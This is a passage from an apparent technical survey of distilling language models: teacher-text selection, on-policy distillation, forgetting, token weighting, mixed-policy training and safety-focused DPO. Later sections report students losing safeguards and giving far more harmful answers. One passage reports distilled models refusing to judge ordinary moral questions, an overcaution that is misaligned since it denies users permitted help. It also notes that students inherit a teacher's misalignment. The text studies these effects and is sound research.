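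The measure is not derived from theory, and its average correlation falls to about 0.70 if the cap is removed or lowered from 100 to 50. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics, where pretraining may have covered most of the steps a student needs. When the target text contains facts that are new to the student, the token to learn may rank far down the student's list.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, arrived at a similar preference by asking which text would make the training loss fall fastest. Let $\ell_k$ be the average surprisal of solution $k$ and $b_k$ the average squared length of its logit gradients, with $\bar\ell$ and $\bar b$ the averages over all solutions to the same problem. Their score is proportional to

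$$2b_k - \frac{\bar b}{\bar \ell}\,\ell_k$$

A token's squared gradient is never larger than 2, while its surprisal can grow without limit, so extremely unlikely tokens lower the score. For a given target probability, the gradient is largest when the rest of the student's probability is concentrated on a few wrong tokens. The solutions that LARK selected had an average token probability of 0.282, compared with 0.449 for all candidates.

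Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on one solution per problem, scored 58.0% with solutions selected by LARK, 50.9% with the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, 48.4% with random solutions and 46.4% with the most likely solutions. But LARK gave high scores to solutions from the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4, which were among the worst teachers in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The scoring method may partly explain this disagreement, because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which favours students whose answers vary.

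LARK favours text where the student is wrong and has concentrated its probability on a few tokens, which also seems to conflict with the finding that confident conflicts cause forgetting. Both may be right, because the text LARK selects may teach the student more and also make it forget more. Diao and colleagues gave such tokens less weight in training to protect the student's other abilities, while Yu and colleagues measured only mathematics and science, so they would have missed forgetting elsewhere.

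### Rewriting the text or retraining the teacher

When no available text suits the student, developers can change the text. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples of programming work by the much stronger Claude Fable 5. One student learned from the teacher's reasoning and answers, and another learned from the same answers with new reasoning written by a model trained to imitate the Qwen family's style. The new reasoning raised scores on the coding tests HumanEval+ (from 64.6% to 68.3%) and MBPP+ (from 52.4% to 59.5%).

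Wang suspects that the Qwen style was easier to learn, but the two versions of the reasoning may have differed in other ways. Each result comes from a single training run, and Wang offers a related data service. The 3.7-point difference is six of HumanEval+'s 164 problems, and at an earlier checkpoint the original reasoning was 10 points ahead on that test. When Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, wrote both the reasoning and the answers, the student scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. The familiar style did not make up for a weaker teacher in that run, but because the answers also changed, the result can't isolate the effect of style.

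In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the teacher to the student before distillation. The simplest way is to train the teacher to match the student's probabilities, but the teacher then learns the student's mistakes. In a test on questions about dates, a 3-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% within 80 steps. Its 0.5-billion-parameter student improved from 30.2% to 38.5% when it learned from the step-40 teacher, but dropped to 29.0% with the step-80 teacher.

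Lei and colleagues use GRPO instead. The teacher writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers and for a low KL divergence between its distributions and the student's. At first the KL reward covers only the tokens and vocabulary entries where the two models differ most, and it covers more of them as training proceeds. Another term penalizes long steps, but less so when both models are uncertain at the start of a step, since such steps may be important for the reasoning.

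The table gives average scores on four tests of dates, science and common sense. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities in the first two rows and from text the teacher wrote in the last two.

| Teacher and student | Learning from | Original teacher | Teacher trained to match the student | TeacherGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 0.5B | probabilities | 39.2 | 39.6 | 45.5 |
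| Gemma 3, 1B to 270M | probabilities | 24.1 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B to 0.5B | text | 37.4 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1B to 270M | text | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

The adapted teachers remained about as accurate as the originals. On the harder MATH problems, the gains were mostly below one point, and the Qwen student that learned from text scored highest with the simpler method, at 30.0% compared with 28.1% for TeacherGRPO. The teachers had only 1 and 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much larger model could adapt to a small student without losing the reasoning that makes it useful.

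### Copied length and misplaced effort

A student can become more accurate without learning when to think longer. For each model, Hu and colleagues computed the correlation between the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens it used on a problem and the logarithm of the time people took on the same problem. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a correlation of 0.64, so it generally wrote more on problems that took people longer. Its six students averaged 0.34, while the instruction-tuned models of the same sizes averaged 0.53.

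The students copied the overall verbosity of their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning lengths had a similar spread, but their long solutions often came on different problems. Across problems, the students' effort had a correlation of 0.32 with the teacher's, slightly lower than the instruction-tuned models' 0.39, although this difference could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues also report that distillation multiplies the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44, whatever the problem's difficulty. That figure describes averages for whole models and cannot hold for every problem. If distillation multiplied every length by the same number, the logarithm of each length would increase by the same constant, and the correlation with human response times would not change. The correlation was much lower in the students, so their reasoning must have lengthened by different amounts on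 different problems, in a way that did not follow difficulty.

The comparison models may not be the exact checkpoints from which the students started, so the fall from 0.53 to 0.34 may not accurately measure the effect of distillation. Human response time is only one measure of difficulty, and a model may reasonably find different problems hard. Still, the gap between teacher and students is large, and the students' higher accuracy can obscure it.

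Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training method. Reinforcement learning strengthens long reasoning only if it helps produce correct answers. In SFT, the loss includes every token of a solution, whether it is a decisive step or filler, and nothing rewards the student for stopping at the right time. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation by training the same students with reinforcement learning. They suggest letting students practise on problems themselves, using the teacher's reasoning as a starting point rather than as text to copy.

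## Scoring the student's own text instead of copying the teacher's

A student that learns by copying trains only on text its teacher wrote. When it later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a point that the teacher's text never reached, and in a long solution one mistake can lead to another. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch because the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it.

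### How a score becomes an update

In each training step, the student first samples a response to a prompt. The training program then runs the teacher once over the finished response to find the probability that the teacher would have given each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$r_k = \log\frac{p_T(y_k \mid c_k)}{p_S(y_k \mid c_k)}$$

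Here $c_k$ is the prompt and the tokens before position $k$. The reward is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The optimizer then raises or lowers the token's log-probability in proportion to the reward.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a 4-billion-parameter student that treated a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

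The reward comes from the reverse KL divergence, which at one position is $\sum_v p_S(v)\,[\log p_S(v) - \log p_T(v)]$. Differentiating it gives two sums. One of them, $\sum_v p_S(v)\,\nabla \log p_S(v)$, is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The other gives

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_S}\!\left[\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}\;\nabla \log p_S(v)\right]$$

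This is the policy gradient of reinforcement learning with the log-ratio as the reward. Each token the student samples therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the direction that lowers the reverse KL at its position. The derivation treats the preceding text as fixed, so the update ignores how a token affects the text that follows. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the update is therefore not the exact gradient for a whole response. Thinking Machines tried counting the rewards of later tokens as well and saw no improvement.

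Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8. If the student writes the token, the reward is $\log(0.8/0.08) \approx 2.30$, and the update pushes the token's logit up by 2.30 × 0.92 = 2.12. But the student writes this token only 8% of the time. Suppose it otherwise writes a single alternative, with probabilities of 0.92 under the student and 0.2 under the teacher. The alternative has a reward of −1.53, and lowering its probability pushes the first token's logit up by 0.12. The average push over both outcomes is 0.28. With SFT on the teacher's text, it would be 0.72, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

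For any token $v$ with reward $r(v)$, the average push on its logit is

$$p_S(v)\,\big[\,r(v) + \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\,\big]$$

As the student's probability for a token falls toward zero, the reward grows only logarithmically, while the push on the token's logit is also multiplied by $p_S(v)$, so the push vanishes. Suppose the teacher divides its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The rarer token has a reward of 6.2, but the student samples it only once in 1,000 attempts, so the average push on its logit is 0.007, compared with 0.499 for SFT. Text that the student never samples gives no signal. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary removes the randomness of sampling, but Zhang and colleagues show that the factor $p_S(v)$ remains.

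### From MiniLLM to a common method

Two papers from 2023 established the approach for language models. *MiniLLM* replaced forward KL with reverse KL because forward KL trains a student to cover everything the teacher might write, which can lead it to give probability to text the teacher would never write. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely kinds of response. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation, which trains on text from the student. In one of its experiments, teacher and student were both copies of FLAN T5-Large. The teacher, fine-tuned on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, scored 20.5%, and the student, which had not been fine-tuned, scored 14.4%. After the student was trained on the teacher's scores of the student's own text, it scored higher than the teacher.

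Thinking Machines first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 400,000 teacher-written solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the examples is included. They extrapolated this estimate from a trend, and a 10-point gain on AIME 2024 means only three more problems solved. The Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4% after 1,800 hours of processor time with on-policy distillation, and 67.6% after 17,920 hours with reinforcement learning.

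In both cases the student had already trained on a lot of teacher text, so the results show that on-policy distillation works well after SFT, but not that it can replace SFT.

### Why on-policy updates forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under SFT and under GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on those benchmarks.

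To find out why, they needed many cheap training runs, so they turned to a small network that classifies images. It learned to recognize items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even digit, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. The best predictor of how much the network forgot about clothing was

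$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{fine-tuned}})\big]$$

measured only on the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%, which agrees with the weak link between parameter change and forgetting in the token-masking experiments. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

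Shenfeld and colleagues then changed the divergence directly by choosing the SFT labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible divergence. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Fixed training text therefore causes little forgetting if it stays close enough to what the model would have written.

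Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also lowers the probability of wrong responses. It found that the difference depended on who had written the text. On the chemistry questions, a version that only reinforced the student's correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, a preference loss that lowers the probability of wrong responses from another model, behaved like SFT.

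Sampling keeps a model close to its starting point. Suppose a student answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6 and gives two correct solutions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling from the student and discarding the wrong answers leaves the correct solutions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution over correct answers is closer. A dataset that contains only the rarer solution would move the student 2.30 nats away. The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the original. The divergence in the opposite direction is the best predictor of forgetting, but in the small network the two directions predicted it almost equally well (93% and 96%).

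The argument only partly applies to distillation. A student rewarded for correctness can settle on the nearest distribution that earns the reward, but reverse KL reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher, however different the two were at the start. Sampling from the student probably keeps each step small, but a long run with a very different teacher could still take the student far from its original behaviour. A student that matches its teacher will also reproduce any misaligned behaviour the teacher has.

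Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to reverse forgetting. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data that the model had written itself, then applied the method on chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
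| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Because the teacher was the original model, distillation could only bring the student back toward its earlier behaviour. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about forgetting when the teacher is a different model.

SFT on likely text can still make a model worse. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after SFT on responses it had just sampled from itself, at every practical learning rate. Such text should leave the model unchanged on average, but each batch differs slightly from the model's distribution and so shifts the model a little. Thinking Machines suspects that the fixed text then becomes increasingly off-policy. These small errors do not accumulate in the same way in on-policy distillation, because the student keeps generating new text and the teacher stays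 fixed.

### Where the log-ratio puts its weight

The log-ratio can still give too much weight to tokens that have low probability under both models, and too little to tokens the student is confident about. Each row of the table shows a token that the student has written. The fourth column gives the push on its logit, $r(1-p_S)$, and the last column gives the push if the update used the difference $p_T - p_S$ instead.

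| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward | Push with the log-ratio | Push with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | +2.30 | +2.12 | +0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | +2.30 | +2.30 | +0.0009 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.64 | −0.03 | −0.45 |

Tokens like the one in the middle row are uncommon but can dominate training. *DIAL-OPD* replaced such tokens in an experiment with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Among the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, they made up 20.6% of the tokens (about 2% of all the text) but 49.8% of the total reward. Replacing them raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 25.6% to 38.4%. Training on every token gave 30.2%.

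The formulas suggest a reason. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a small step, a sampled token's probability changes by the step size multiplied by between $|r|\,p_S(1-p_S)^2$ and twice that amount. The token in the middle row therefore gains several hundred times less probability than the one in the top row, although it changes the shared parameters slightly more. If its reward were negative, the update would lower the probability of an already unlikely token, which produces the squeezing effect.

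However, leaving out a random fifth of all tokens also gave 38.4%, so removing the doubly unlikely tokens was not the only way to improve on full training. The benefit was much smaller for a 4-billion-parameter student, which scored 72.6% when trained on a random 30% of tokens and 71.2% when trained on all of them. *DIAL-OPD* attributes the difference between the students to the smaller one's limited capacity.

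Its remedy selects tokens by the score

$$|r|^{\,1-\beta}\;|p_T - p_S|^{\,\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, this is the size of the reward, and the tokens in the top two rows of the table tie. When $\beta$ is 1, it is the difference in probability, and the token in the top row scores 800 times as high as the one in the second. The small student averaged 24.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens with $\beta$ at 1, compared with 19.4% when trained on all tokens.

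*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite fault, shown in the bottom row. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, it assigned a probability above 0.9 to about 72% of the tokens it wrote. These tokens received only 2.4% of the total gradient on the logits. This could mean that the student and teacher already agreed on them, so Cao and colleagues trained a student on the confident tokens alone. It still improved substantially, though less than a student trained on all tokens.

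Their method treats each sampled token as a yes-or-no prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p_T \log p_S - (1-p_T)\log(1-p_S)$$

The push on the token's logit is then exactly $p_T - p_S$, and the share of the gradient on confident tokens rises to 46.5%. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 29.0% before training, 44.4% with the log-ratio and 51.8% with the new loss. Removing only the factor $1-p_S$ gave 49.1%, so most of the gain came from strengthening the updates on confident tokens. In three other teacher-student pairs, the new loss scored only 1.0 to 2.1 points higher.

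The estimate of the reverse KL gradient is correct on average, even though it pushes weakly on confident tokens. If the student gives two tokens 0.95 and 0.05 and the teacher gives each 0.5, about 78% of the average correction comes when the student writes the less likely token, which happens 5% of the time. A short training run may contain too few of those cases. The new loss makes the correction whichever token the student writes, but it no longer minimizes reverse KL.

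### Which disagreements help

A teacher and student may disagree only about wording, as when the teacher prefers "4" to "four". In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested how often the teacher's scores point toward right answers, without training any model. They sampled 200 responses to each question from Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B, then tens of thousands of continuations from chosen points. They used these samples to estimate the student's chance of success after each possible next token, and from those estimates calculated the update that would raise the chance of success fastest at each position. They then computed the cosine between that update and the distillation update.

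On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the cosine averaged only 0.03 for both students, with a standard deviation above 0.8. At a single token, the teacher's correction was almost as likely to point away from the right answer as toward it. The average was higher in responses that reached a wrong answer (for the larger student, 0.058, compared with 0.001 in correct responses). It also rose with the divergence between teacher and student, so the correction was more often useful where they disagreed. But the correlations were below 0.05, far too weak to identify the helpful tokens.

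Larger teachers gave the 0.6-billion-parameter student less useful scores than a copy of the student that could see a correct solution. The averages were about 0.017 for the larger teachers and 0.047 for the copy, though the uncertainty was large. Similarly, small students often learned more from weaker teachers' text than from stronger teachers' text. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that a teacher's ability was a poor guide to how well training would go. Training went better when the teacher gave higher probabilities to tokens in the student's correct responses than to tokens in its incorrect ones.

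If most corrections are noise, a student may not need many of them. Liu and colleagues tested nine pairings of teacher and student and found that training on one randomly chosen token per response improved reasoning. Training on one or two tokens with extreme rewards matched or beat training on all tokens in most cases. Small students with large teachers gained more from tokens with negative rewards, while students at least as large as their teachers gained more from tokens with positive rewards. Some of the best students ended with a higher reverse KL from the teacher than they had before training, so better reasoning cannot come only from imitating the teacher more closely.

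These results seem to conflict with those of *DIAL-OPD*, where training on the 10% of tokens with the largest rewards did worse than training on all of them. Liu and colleagues found that performance first falls as the number of tokens shrinks and recovers only when very few are left. This may explain part of the conflict. The student in *DIAL-OPD* was also smaller than any of theirs.

### What the student never writes

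On-policy distillation can strengthen a behaviour only if the student sometimes shows it. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues used a statistic they call coverage. At each position, they took the teacher's most likely tokens until these made up 90% of its probability, then added up the student's probabilities for the same tokens.

Two students were trained with the same teacher, JustRL-1.5B. One was the model that reinforcement learning had turned into that teacher, and it had high coverage and learned well. The other, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had much lower coverage. At positions where it differed most from the teacher and was confident in its own choice, its forward KL from the teacher rose during training. At positions with low coverage, the divergence sometimes fell, but only by a little compared with the initial gap.

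The worst mismatch was in how the two models end a response. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote its usual end marker, the reward was −22.5, meaning the teacher gave the marker less than a billionth of the probability the student gave it. The update made the student's marker less likely but did little to make the teacher's preferred token more likely, because the student hardly ever wrote that token. With continued training, the student produced long, repetitive responses. Its token probabilities still overlapped heavily with the teacher's, because the teacher also assigns high probability to more repetition after repetitive text. The divergence measured on the student's own text can therefore fall even as its responses get worse.

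Mismatched positions also disturb the rest of the response. In a sample of 200 positions, the end marker accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another through the shared parameters. When an update covered only one position, almost every sampled token moved in the direction of its reward, compared with about half in normal training.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to use forward KL wherever the student's coverage is low or the student greatly underestimates much of the teacher's probability. Forward KL pushes each logit by $p_T - p_S$, which stays large when $p_S$ is near zero. With three sizes of Qwen3, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming. SFT before distillation also helps because it makes the teacher's tokens likely enough for the student to sample them.

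### Adding the teacher's text to the student's

Mixed-policy training shows the student text it would not write itself, and does not need a separate SFT stage to do so. It adds a teacher's response to the group of responses the student samples in GRPO, and a reward function scores them all. This is reinforcement learning rather than distillation, because the teacher contributes text but no probabilities. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the student often learns little from the added text, and called this problem gradient starvation.

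GRPO's objective contains the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability before the update. For a teacher's token, common implementations replace the denominator with a constant, and the pull on the token's logit is then proportional to

$$p_S\,(1-p_S)$$

This is the same effect as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so the unlikely tokens that the student most needs to learn contribute almost nothing. Keeping the original ratio doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO stops rewarding an increase once the ratio passes a limit, here 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.0001 would reach that limit at 0.000128.

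Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an invented drug, AHA-Medicine, which only the teacher's responses mentioned. The student earned a reward of 0.5 for naming it as the most powerful medicine of 2026, and 1.0 for recognizing that it was fictitious. With reinforcement learning alone, the student never came across the name. With standard mixed-policy training, it saw the name repeatedly, but its reward stayed near zero. With SFT followed by reinforcement learning, its reward plateaued at 0.5.

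OnePO handles teacher tokens differently in two ways. It sets the denominator of the ratio to at least 0.1, so an unlikely token's probability can rise to 0.128 before the ratio reaches the limit. It also divides out the factor $p_S$, which restores the full SFT pull on unlikely tokens in well-scored responses. A separate rule, teacher retirement, drops the teacher's response when one of the student's own responses scores at least as well. In the AHA-Medicine test, the student trained with OnePO reached a reward of 1.0.

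The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical questions, with GPT-5 Chat's responses as the teacher's text. The table gives scores on HealthBench, where a judge model grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 |
| OnePO | 65.4 |
| OnePO without the minimum denominator | 49.1 |
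| OnePO without the restored pull | 57.3 |
| OnePO without teacher retirement | 52.7 |

Every incomplete version did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher. Starvation explains why the teacher's text would fail to help, but not why it would do harm. A high-scoring teacher response may do harm by raising the group's average score in GRPO. Training would then make some of the student's own responses less likely when it would otherwise have reinforced them, while the student learned little from the teacher's response. Without retirement, the score also fell close to the teacher's own 51.9, which suggests that training kept pulling the student back to text it could already improve on.

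Chen and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OnePO on more data. It scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a version built around clinicians' tasks, up from 33.3 before this training and above GPT-6 Astra's 62.5. On MedXpertQA, a difficult multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, its score rose only from 40.8 to 48.1, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64.4. The training used grading criteria much like those of HealthBench, so it improved how the model answers more than what it knows.

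## Safety training with a stronger model's responses

A recipe that improves a student's skills may not improve its safety, and may even weaken it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested both with the same method. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on 10,000 preference pairs in which only the source of the responses varied.

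### Seven sources of preference pairs

Three of the designs always used the student's own response as the dispreferred one. The preferred response came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, or from an existing dataset in which people had chosen it. A fourth design used that dataset's original pairs. In the other three, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool generated by eleven models, by the six students, or by only the student being trained.

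The source of the preferred responses hardly affected general skills. With prompts from UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58% on five benchmarks whether the preferred responses came from GPT-4o or from the student. For each of the six models, scores with the best and worst sources differed by at most two points.

The safety runs used prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The researchers then gave each student 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5.

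| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model's | Student's | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Dataset's | Student's | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| Dataset's | Dataset's | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
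| Best of six students' | Worst of six students' | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best of eleven models' | Worst of eleven models' | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Every student was safest when it had written both the preferred and the rejected responses. Results were worst, usually by a wide margin, in the three designs where the student wrote only the rejected responses.

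Unlikely preferred text can't be the main cause, because two of the designs used the same preferred responses from the dataset and had very different results. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27% of requests when the dispreferred responses also came from the dataset, but to 64% when it had written them itself. The strength of the model that wrote the preferred responses doesn't explain the results either. The responses in SafeRLHF came from versions of Alpaca, an early open model, and preferring them to the student's own was about as bad as preferring GPT-4o's.

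### Learning who wrote the response

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the results to how easily a model can distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the student's. They trained a linear classifier to separate preferred from dispreferred responses. When GPT-4o had written one set and the student the other, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when the student had written both. A student can therefore lower the DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs by learning features that identify the writer, without learning what makes a response safe.

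The training loss fits this account. It fell almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the student's own pairs. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as here, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of about 46 nats between the two log-ratios. If each response has 100 tokens, an average shift of 0.23 nats per token produces this gap. At that loss, the weight $w$ on the pair's gradient has dropped to 2% of its starting value, so the pair has almost no further influence, regardless of what the student has learned about safety.

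Across all the models and datasets, harmful answers were rarest when the two sides were moderately separable. The researchers suggest that very similar responses give too weak a signal, because they may hardly differ in safety or even have contradictory labels. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that making a dataset less separable would make the student safer.

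They also looked for the features that revealed the writer, using pairs that compared the dataset's preferred responses with the student's. Before any controls, 51% of answers were harmful. Matching the average length of the two sides gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. With 100 requests, the standard error is about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. The difference must lie in some other feature, or in a combination of features that no single control removed.

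Another explanation is that responses were labeled as preferred based only on which model wrote them, without checking that they were safer. The students had already had safety training, so they presumably refused some of the requests, and DPO would then have made those refusals less likely. Razin and colleagues saw a similar drop in refusals when both responses in a pair were refusals. The squeezing effect is a less plausible cause, at least early in training, because a student doesn't assign low probability to its own responses.

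The results from the pools support this second explanation. The pool of eleven models included GPT-4o and the larger open models, but a reward model chose the preferred response by quality. All six students became much safer than they did when GPT-4o's responses were automatically preferred. A direct test would have a reward model choose between GPT-4o's response and the student's. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe such a variant, but their full table of safety scores doesn't include it.

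### How much of the contrast comes from the tests

The five general benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and training on 10,000 preference pairs may barely change scores on them. On AlpacaEval, where models write full answers, Huang and Goyal found a large difference between sources for one student and a small difference in the opposite direction for another student. So part of the contrast between skills and safety probably reflects the choice of tests.

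Mistral-7B v0.3 averaged 50% whether it was trained on GPT-4o's responses or its own, but its scores on individual tests differed. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 37% with GPT-4o's responses and 43% with its own. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 50% with GPT-4o's responses and 39% with its own. All six students scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's responses, though training on those responses also made them far less safe.

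The safety test is small, but the main gap, 56% against 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, is more than six standard errors, much too large to be chance. Smaller differences, such as 26% against 30% for the two mixed pools, could be due to chance.

Relying on a single judge, GPT-4o, is a more serious weakness. The researchers also counted harmful answers with a keyword measure, which often disagreed with GPT-4o. For Mistral-7B v0.1 trained on the six students' pool, the keyword measure counted 89% of answers as harmful, while GPT-4o counted 3%. By the keyword measure, training on GPT-4o's responses still did worse than training on the student's own for five of the six models. However, training on the pool of eleven models' responses did better than training on the student's own for five models and tied for the sixth. The evidence against automatically preferring the stronger model is therefore firmer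 than the evidence that the student should write all its own training responses.

A repeat with 10,000 prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, gave the same pattern, but the same group ran it. The table of safety scores also omits the students' scores before DPO, so it is unclear whether training on the GPT-4o pairs removed safeguards or failed to add any.

### Safeguards in models that learned to reason

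Students can also lose safeguards when they copy text unrelated to safety. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same sizes and families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The SFT group has three s1.1 models, trained on a small, curated set of worked reasoning. The reinforcement-learning group includes DeepScaleR and Qwen3 models, and the distillation group has four students of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives group averages in percent.

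| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, adversarial instructions naming no group | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

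Distillation kept toxicity close to the level of the instruction-tuned models but roughly doubled stereotyping under neutral instructions. It improved privacy. When the prompt contained people's personal details and three examples of declining to reveal them, the distilled models leaked the next person's details in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models and 82.7% for the SFT models. When the three examples revealed the details instead, the distilled models leaked them in 49.7% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 96.5% and the SFT models in 88.2%.

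The distilled models did worst at refusing harmful requests. Their safety score, the share of adversarial requests that did not get a harmful answer, was 20%, compared with 80% for their instruction-tuned counterparts. Yet they were more cautious about ordinary moral questions, refusing to judge 32% of them, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models.

Some of these differences may have little to do with the training method. The distilled models also learned by SFT on worked reasoning, and the three groups contain different models of different sizes. As in Hu and colleagues' comparison, the instruction-tuned models may not be the students' exact starting points.

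Kini and colleagues suggest that safeguards weaken as a model's responses drift from those of the instruction-tuned model, which they measure by KL divergence. The 1.5-billion-parameter SFT model had drifted furthest, and the SFT group often had the worst scores. But on the neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled model and the one trained with reinforcement learning had similar divergences (357 and 346 nats), although toxicity was much lower in the distillation group. The divergence also adds up over all the tokens in a response, so long reasoning raises it even when each token has changed little.

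### Copying safety reasoning

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of these distilled models, can also generate training text that makes them safer. The method comes from deliberative alignment. Developers give a reasoning model a written safety policy with each request and collect its reasoning and answer. They then remove the policy and run SFT on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that the student learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) explains that the model originally learned from its own reasoning. Later projects used reasoning from a different model.

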